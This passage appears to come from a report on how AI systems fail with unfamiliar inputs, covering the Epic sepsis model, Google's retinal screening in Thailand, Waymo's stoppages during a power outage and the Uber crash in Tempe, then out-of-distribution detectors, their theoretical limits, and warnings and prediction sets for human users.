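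Doctors were also watching these patients and caught many of the sepsis cases the model missed. But according to the paper, the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

There is fairly good evidence that differences between hospitals contributed to the poor results. The first version of the Epic sepsis model used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at centres with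 more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's version of the same announcement.

However, part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's comes from different definitions of sepsis rather than unfamiliar patients. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition imprecise. The effect resembles concept shift, since the same patient could be labeled differently under the two definitions.

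The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can do well in a test by relying on the order without giving the doctor any new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

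At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold that also flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. In the 2021 study, the old version flagged the same share of patients without sepsis but caught only 33% of cases. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different patients, but it suggests a real improvement.

The 60% figure also leaves out some of the sickest patients. The new version does not give reliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

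The hospitals still differed widely. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at each site had sepsis, so most alerts were false.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from that adjustment. The alerts may also have made the model look better than it was, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and the researchers identified sepsis partly by those orders. The number of sepsis cases did not rise noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, which makes this less of a concern. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

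According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025. The hospitals that publish tests of it are mostly research centres, so their results may not be typical of other hospitals. The tests also cover only one product, so they cannot show how often hospital models in general fail on unfamiliar patients.

### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

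Google's eye-screening system checked photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It did not have to give an answer for every photograph, a safeguard the sepsis model lacked.

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

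For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's deep learning system. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain quality. But the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

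Patients with rejected images then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing work or finding transport. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs. They were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed no disease, because the system's rule still required a referral. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

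The satellite-image models that Lehmann and colleagues tested stayed confident when clouds covered the ground. Google's system was safer in this respect, because a photograph it rejected could not lead to a wrong diagnosis, but the rejections made things harder for patients and nurses.

The rejected images differed from the training data in quality, but that alone doesn't show the model would have misread them. The standard for rejecting images was a design choice, and a looser one would have accepted more of them. Some images may also have been too dark or blurred for anyone to read. Beede notes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that problems such as blur can hide the parts of the eye needed for a diagnosis, and that clinicians differ on which images they can use.

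The skill of the person taking the photograph matters too. MDedge, a medical news service, reports on a comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics, which had a trained photographer. Better training might therefore prevent many rejections without changing the model.

During the study, Google's researchers began having eye specialists first review rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of automatically sending those patients to an ophthalmologist. People still had to handle these cases, but fewer patients made unnecessary journeys.

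A related study suggests that the system's readings were accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system was right about vision-threatening disease 94.7% of the time and specialists 93.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The system caught 91.4% of the patients with such disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists.

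In the same study, 31.5% of patients received a referral, for reasons that included disease, poor eyesight and unusable images. We therefore can't tell from this figure how many trips were due to rejected photographs. The rejection rate in Beede's clinics is also a poor guide to rates elsewhere, because it depended on those clinics' lighting, cameras and staff.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

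Waymo runs driverless taxis that can send requests for help to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major intersections. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

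Waymo explained the sequence a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. So many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for a reply, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

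By then the city was urging residents to stay off the roads. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in stages.

Waymo had already written a rule for dark traffic lights, so they were not a new kind of input for its cars. The company says its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages. In this outage, unusually many cars met dark lights at once.

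Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the problem an "operational management failure". That seems a better description of the stoppages than a software failure, but the two explanations overlap. Software with higher confidence at unlit traffic lights would have sent fewer requests to remote staff, and a larger remote staff could have answered the requests that remained.

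Waymo blames the gridlock mostly on the outage. The dark traffic lights would have slowed traffic even without its cars, and police had to direct vehicles at some intersections. Waymo does not say how many requests its staff received or how long cars waited, so outsiders can't tell how much its cars added to the delays.

The 7,000 crossings are not much help here, because even if 99% of them had gone smoothly, 70 cars would still have got stuck, and each could have blocked the traffic behind it. One outage also cannot show how often such backlogs occur, because on most days a whole fleet does not face the same problem at once.

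Waymo responded mainly by giving its cars information about local power failures so that they can cross intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks. It will make the cars safer only if the checks were mostly unnecessary, which is plausible because Waymo introduced them as a precaution in its early days. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads as well as cut the power, so knowing about the outage would not be enough.

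### The last six seconds in Tempe

A Waymo car can stop and wait for an answer when its software is uncertain, even if this holds up traffic. But a car travelling at 44 miles an hour (71 km/h) towards a pedestrian has only a few seconds to respond.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The lidar mentioned in the table is a sensor that measures distance with lasers.

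| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar labels her an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Label changes to vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
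| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path, and the system recognises an emergency but holds back from braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
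| 0.02 | Operator's action switches the system off | Begins to steer left |

The car struck the woman at 39 miles an hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision and travelling at about 20 metres a second. Uber allowed the system to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, which would stop the car in 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which raises the stopping distance to about 42 metres. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was only about 22 metres from the point of collision.

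The system recognised the emergency late because it failed to predict that the pedestrian would walk into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not take jaywalking pedestrians into account. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded its record of her earlier movements. It usually assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

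The system then waited for a second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her that the delay had begun. It also would not brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. It alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

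About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was switching off. An alert when the sensors first detected the woman might therefore have given the operator enough time to avoid her, although that is harder than taking the wheel on an open road. But an alert for every object with an uncertain label would probably have caused many false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid.

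The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. She glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a system closely when it usually works. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in safety systems, including automatic emergency braking, whenever its own system was driving. The other contributing factors were weak state oversight and the woman's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

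Uber hadn't designed its system for jaywalking pedestrians, even though its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. This doesn't prove that the training data lacked people pushing bicycles across roads. The changing labels suggest that she was hard for the system to classify, but discarding her earlier movements was a separate fault. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changed. It also let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe and left Volvo's safety systems on.

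Uber's earlier records gave little indication of how often such a crash might happen. They listed 37 other crashes and incidents with test cars in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. One death in about 50,000 trips is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. That range probably overstates the risk, because it counts only trips on a route that drew attention because someone had died there.

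## Can software detect unfamiliar inputs?

Google's eye-screening system in Thailand rejected photographs that fell below a set quality standard. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector makes a more general check by scoring how much an input differs from the model's training data and flagging the input if the score crosses a threshold.

Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) tested several detectors on CheXnet, a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions, in *A knee cannot have lung disease*. If a patient has X-rays of several body parts, staff may mix up the labels and send the model a picture of a knee. The model has no label for knees, so it may report a lung disease. A radiologist would see the mistake at once, but a hospital may use the model to decide which images the radiologist reads first. If the model reports a collapsed lung in the knee image, the radiologist could read that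 image first, delaying treatment for a patient who has the condition.

### Five kinds of score

The examples here use invented numbers and a chest model with only three labels: pneumonia, fluid and no finding.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its top answer:

s(x) = max_c p(c|x)

Suppose a chest X-ray gets logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the three labels. Its highest probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 94%. If a knee X-ray gets 1, 0.5 and 0, its highest probability is 51%, so flagging images below 70% separates the two. This score measures how clearly one label stands out from the others. The method misses a knee X-ray if the model is overconfident and gives it 94% too. It also flags ordinary chest X-rays that fit two diagnoses equally well.

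The energy score depends on how large the logits f_k are, as well as on the gaps between them:

s(x) = log Σ_k e^(f_k)

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this number.) The chest X-ray scores 4.07. Suppose the knee image gets logits of 1, −2 and −3. The gaps between them are the same as for the chest, so the softmax probability is still 94%, but the energy score is only 1.07. The knee image matches every label poorly, and one slightly less poorly than the rest. This score fails on an unfamiliar image with a strong cue for one label. If the model has learned to associate metal wires with one of its diagnoses, a metal screw in a knee might produce a large logit.

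Other detectors look at the model's features, the list of numbers that it computes just before its logits. The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features e(x) with the average features μ_c of each class:

d²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ describes how the features of familiar images vary around their class averages. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, and the nearest class average is zero on both. An image at (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/1² = 4, and an image at (0, 1) has a squared distance of 1²/0.2² = 25. The second image is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but its squared distance here is larger because familiar images rarely vary that much in the second feature.

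A nearest-neighbour detector measures an input's distance from the closest training examples instead of from an average. If three training images have values of 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0 on some feature, a new image at 3.0 is only 0.6 from their average but 1.8 from the nearest of them. However, this method requires storing the features of the training images.

Both distance scores fail if the model never learned the features that would set the new input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images barely better than guessing.

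A fourth approach trains several models and measures how much they disagree. Let H be entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Then:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If one model gives pneumonia a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models give 50% because the image is ambiguous, the disagreement is zero. The score also misses mistakes that the models share, such as relying on the same misleading letter in the corner of an X-ray. Li and colleagues point out that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, because more data leave the models less room to differ. In their test with three classes of image, adding familiar training data made this kind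 of detection worse.

Finally, developers can train the model on known outliers, as Hein and colleagues did with images of noise. The general method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar inputs + α · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

The function ℓ is cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that differ from the target. The target u gives every label the same probability, and α sets the weight of the outliers. With three labels, if the model gives a knee probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the penalty is 3.08. The penalty is lowest, at 1.10, when each label gets a third, so training pushes the model towards equal probabilities on outliers.

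This works best if the training outliers resemble the ones that arrive later, which developers can seldom arrange. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that they therefore use a large, varied collection instead. Li and colleagues tested a related method, an extra "anything else" label, on a model that classifies keyboards and porcupines. With cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers, the model flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble flagging hamsters and mice. They also found that outlier exposure can make a model less accurate on familiar objects under new conditions, because it has learned to assign low confidence to anything unusual.

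### Results on X-rays of other body parts

Wollek and colleagues trained CheXnet on 78,468 chest X-rays. They then tested it on other chest X-rays and on three collections of other images: mixed body parts, upper limbs and children's hands.

Their own method, in-distribution voting, trains the model on outliers so that it learns to reject all its labels when it sees one. A healthy chest would also have no disease labels, so the researchers added a "no finding" label to tell the two apart. In use, each label has its own threshold, and the detector flags an image only if no label passes.

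The table gives each method's AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen chest X-ray gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen image of something else, with ties counting as half.

| Detector | Mixed body parts | Upper limbs | Children's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Highest logit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
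| Energy | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Voting, trained on photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| Voting, trained on photographs and mixed X-rays | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Without a detector, CheXnet accepted every image. The highest logit replaces the highest softmax probability because CheXnet scores each condition separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 100%. Using the highest logit works almost exactly as well as using the energy score, probably because the energy of a single label, log(1 + e^f), increases with the logit f.

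The Mahalanobis result is perhaps the most useful, since that method needed no outliers. The best voting result is less convincing because the outliers in training came from the same collection as one of the three tests. When the researchers trained only on children's hands, voting scored 1.00 on other children's hands but 0.71 on mixed body parts. Everyday photographs worked surprisingly well as outliers, even though a radiology department would not send them to the model.

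A few thousand outliers did little harm to the diagnoses. The average AUC for the chest labels was 0.830 without outliers and between 0.824 and 0.833 with them. It fell to 0.802 when photographs outnumbered the chest X-rays almost three to one.

These images obviously do not show chests. The study did not test whether a detector would flag a chest X-ray from a new hospital, which is a much more common unfamiliar input and is harder to detect.

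### Why most flags can be false alarms

A hospital also needs to know how many ordinary images a detector will flag. The false-positive rate at 95% detection measures this as the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays are unfamiliar and a detector flags 190 of them. If its false-positive rate is 20%, it also flags 1,960 of the 9,800 familiar images, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. Staff who see ten false alarms for every correct flag may well stop checking. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector raises 490 false alarms and about 28% of its flags are correct. The rate would have to be below 2% for half of the flags to be correct.

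A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In the X-ray tests, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.982. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs would also flag about 9% of familiar ones. At the hospital above, about one flag in six would be correct.

Benchmark papers usually report a figure with a similar name but a different meaning. Their "FPR@95" is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better for both figures, but the benchmark version counts unfamiliar inputs the detector misses rather than false alarms.

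### Clear and subtle differences

Researchers often test detectors on models that recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They separate "far" inputs, such as close-ups of textures, from "near" ones, such as animals and objects that resemble a known category. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists the Textures dataset as far and the NINCO dataset as near.

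*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results on Textures and NINCO for a method using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. On Textures, the method had an AUROC of 0.967 and accepted 18% of the unfamiliar images while keeping 95% of the familiar ones. On NINCO, its AUROC was 0.842 and it accepted 61% of the unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.9997 when the familiar images were small photographs in 100 categories and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits.

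Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from 655 ImageNet images that carry one of the dataset's 1,000 labels but show something outside those categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labeled "electric ray". They combined eight standard classifiers with 21 detectors. At a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images, the best of these combinations still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Even with image-text models, no combination accepted less than 51%.

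In the hospital example, a detector with that 64.4% miss rate would catch only 71 of the 200 unfamiliar images and raise 490 false alarms.

This test is deliberately hard, because people had already confused every image in it with a known category. The best standard classifiers accepted a share of its images 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, where they seem to have accepted roughly 20%. But the test also removes an unfair advantage that detectors may have on other benchmarks. Those take their unfamiliar images from a different source, so a detector may respond to differences in style or camera rather than to the new object.

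Published results can also be too high because of how researchers tune a detector. Developers adjust many detectors using unfamiliar images, then usually test them on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, repeated the test with a collection that the detector had never seen. For one detector that learned from all the model's features, average AUROC dropped from 0.989 to 0.917 on ImageNet, and from 0.945 to 0.747 on CIFAR-100, a smaller set of photographs. A simple score that used no unfamiliar images for tuning reached 0.891 and 0.808. On CIFAR-100, tuning therefore made the detector worse at finding unfamiliar images from a new collection, because it had learned what the tuning collections looked like.

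Lee and Kang found no such problem when developers chose a single constant on a separate validation set. A hospital can reasonably adjust a threshold this way, but it should distrust a near-perfect result unless the test images came from a source not used for tuning.

### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, under broad conditions, adding more training data will not eventually lead to the best possible detector, because the training data contain only familiar inputs.

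Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect partly because they can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose some X-rays are so dark that nobody can tell what they show, and that these make up 30% of familiar images and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of all images are unfamiliar, accepting the dark ones causes errors on 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8% of all images, while flagging them causes errors on 0.98 × 0.30 = 29.4%. If 60% of all images are unfamiliar, accepting the dark ones causes errors on 24% of all images, while flagging them causes errors on 12%. It is therefore better to accept the dark images in the first situation and flag them in the second. The training data are the same in both, so a detector that learns only from them must follow the wrong rule in at least one.

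Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that detection must meet to be learnable. Let R_in and R_out be a detector's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs. Then, for every α:

lowest overall error = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

In the example with 2% unfamiliar images, no single detector can avoid errors on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the left side is at least 0.8%. The right side is zero because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar images, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar images.

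Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection may be impossible to learn. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the examples alone do not determine whether an input in a gap is familiar. Fang and colleagues proved similar limits for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), so evaluating detectors without a fixed threshold does not avoid the problem.

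These theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one that recognises a particular kind, such as images of knees. Fang and colleagues themselves conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They let the number of training examples needed vary by problem, instead of requiring one number that is enough for all. Detection is then learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

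This is close to a nearest-neighbour detector, so it gives that method some theoretical support. But a hospital does not know τ, and τ is tiny or zero when the differences are subtle. Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthened one of the negative results by showing that detection can remain unlearnable, even by their more lenient standard, if all we know is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

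### Do detectors measure unfamiliarity at all?

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which label to choose, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Models were much less sure about these familiar images than about others. Confidence scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. For striped textures, one group of unfamiliar images, the scores did no better than guessing.

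To find the most that the features could reveal, the researchers trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Its AUROC on a hard test stayed below 0.95, even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. No detector that uses those features in the same way could be expected to do better.

Li and colleagues use a simple example to show that this objection also applies to a program that estimates how common each input is in the training data. In it, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally rare, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. A detector based on it has an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that flags the highest values reaches 0.92, despite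 being a terrible model of the familiar data. The best detector depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, and the training data do not contain that information.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts this argument but shows that some reported failures have a simpler cause. One benchmark's "unfamiliar" set included a category from the training data. Removing that category from the set raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911.

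A detector can also be useful when it measures something other than what it is meant to detect, provided the two usually occur together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image's features are, not which body part it shows, but it still separated other body parts from chests very well. The objection by Li and colleagues is strongest for subtle differences that nobody anticipated, which is where a hospital would most like a guarantee.

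### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss many of a model's errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI makes 90 errors on the 900 familiar cases and 45 on the 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 unfamiliar cases, so it would catch 45 of the 135 errors and also flag 55 correct answers.

Predicting errors is therefore a better aim than detecting unfamiliar inputs when a person has to weigh a system's advice. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a program that does some of both. An object detector identifies objects in an image, and a second model, SAM3, searches for the same objects. The program flags any object that SAM3 cannot confirm. Some of the flagged objects are familiar ones that the first detector got wrong. These flags count as false alarms in OOD detection, but a person who relies on the system would want them.

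But an error predictor also has to learn from past cases. If a hospital trains one on the chest model's previous mistakes, the training data will contain no knees, and the predictor's estimates will be least trustworthy on knee images. So even a team that cares only about errors also needs a check for unfamiliar inputs.

Safety engineers have another reason to want such a check. Hodge and colleagues explain that a safety claim applies only to the conditions for which developers specified and tested the system, known as the operational design domain. Once a car leaves those conditions, the evidence for its safety no longer applies, even if its next few decisions happen to be right.

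The two aims can conflict. Developers want a model to give the same answer for a car by day and by night, so they train it to ignore the difference in light. As they succeed, it becomes harder to tell from the model's outputs that it is night. Li and colleagues recommend deciding which differences a model should handle and which it should report, instead of expecting one score to serve both purposes.

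A flag is also little help in deciding what to do next. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that common detectors gave to different kinds of unfamiliar images. The scores separated each kind from the familiar images, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. A blurred chest image, a knee image and a chest image from a new scanner could all get the same score, although the first needs retaking, the second belongs in another queue, and the third may mean that every image from that scanner needs checking.

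## Do warnings and displays of uncertainty help people?

When software detects an unfamiliar input, it can show a warning next to the AI's answer or a list of possible answers instead of one. Either way, the person still has to decide how much to trust the AI.

### Warnings about unusual values

An AI's predictions usually need bigger corrections on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues suspected that people correct both by similar amounts, and tested this in *Warnings and Endorsements* by asking people to adjust an AI's numerical predictions.

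Suppose an AI underestimates delivery times by 2 minutes on familiar routes and by 20 minutes on unfamiliar ones. If someone adds 8 minutes to every prediction, their estimates will be 6 minutes too high on familiar routes and 12 minutes too low on unfamiliar ones.

In the first experiment, some participants saw a mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases, and others saw only one kind. The predictions of those who saw the mix were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than the others' were. Participants who saw only one kind could make much the same adjustment every time, so the gap reflects how hard people found it to treat the two kinds differently.

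The second experiment tested a warning on cases with unusual input values, an "endorsement" on cases with familiar values, and both together. Warnings reduced people's distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If these reductions applied to the first experiment, people who saw both messages would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case.

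Showing both warnings and endorsements worked better than showing warnings alone, which is a little surprising. If every unfamiliar case carries a warning, a case without one must be familiar, so an endorsement adds no information. People apparently don't learn much from the absence of a warning.

The third experiment tested cases just outside the training range, where a model may need hardly any correction, and the messages still helped. For example, the two models described earlier, which agree up to x = 10, differ by only 0.3 at x = 10.1 but by 30 at x = 20. If the warning looks the same at both points, people could easily overcorrect at x = 10.1.

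To show these messages, a system must detect which values are unusual. A developer can store the range of each input in the training data, so a program could have flagged every defendant under 25 in the study by Liu and colleagues. But an X-ray from a new scanner may have no single value outside its training range. Checking values one at a time also misses odd combinations. A height of 150 cm and a weight of 110 kg may each be common in the training data but almost never occur in the same patient. No check on input values can detect pure concept shift.

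Warnings about particular cases give people more to act on than a general instruction to be sceptical, which made hardly any difference in Peters and Scharlau's study. General warnings may still help, since Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that they made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

### How to build a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, called its coverage. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists from the outputs of almost any model. If C(X) is the list for an input X, Y is the correct answer, and α is the error rate that the designer accepts, the method guarantees that

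P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

For 95% coverage, α is 0.05. The designer needs a calibration set: cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 photographs of animals. In the simplest version of the method, the designer looks up the probability the model assigned to each photograph's correct label, sorts the 99 probabilities, and takes the fifth lowest as the threshold. If the threshold is 4%, the list for a new photograph includes every label with a probability of at least 4%. So if the model gives "wolf" 70%, "husky" 22%, "fox" 5% and "coyote" 2%, the list is wolf, husky and fox.

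The guarantee comes from ranking all 100 photographs by the probability the model gives to each one's correct label. If the new photograph comes from the same distribution as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The list leaves out the correct label only if the new photograph takes one of the five lowest places, which happens 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

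However, the 95% is an average over all cases. If 4% of a hospital's patients have an unusual condition, the lists could omit the correct diagnosis for all of them and still reach 95% overall.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift because the new photograph is no longer equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Blur, for example, may lower the probability of the correct label so that it falls below the threshold much more than 5% of the time.

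Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, measured how far coverage, the share of lists that include the correct label, fell on distorted images. They used a more elaborate version of the method, designed to give longer lists for images that are harder for the model to classify. With a target of 95%, coverage was 96% on ordinary photographs. On severely distorted ones, it was 91% for one kind of blur, 72% for another, and in between for artificial snow and frost, though a user would see the same kind of list in every case.

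Coverage would have fallen further if the lists had not grown longer, but a list grows only when the model spreads its probability over more labels. An overconfident model, like the satellite models under cloud, could produce a short list that leaves out the correct answer. If a chest model has no label for knees, no list of its labels can include the correct answer for a knee X-ray.

### Prediction sets on distorted photographs

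Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from such lists. They asked 600 people recruited online to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Four photographs were ordinary and 12 had severe blur, snow or frost. The researchers split participants equally among four displays: no AI, the AI's top answer, its top ten answers, or a prediction set. The top answer and the top-ten list included the AI's confidence in each label, while the prediction set showed only the labels' ranking.

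The table gives the share of correct labels. "Hard" means hard for the AI. The figures for the hard photographs are estimates from a statistical model, except in the "AI alone" column.

| Photographs | AI alone | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Distorted | 52% | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% |
| Distorted and hard, shorter sets | 0% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
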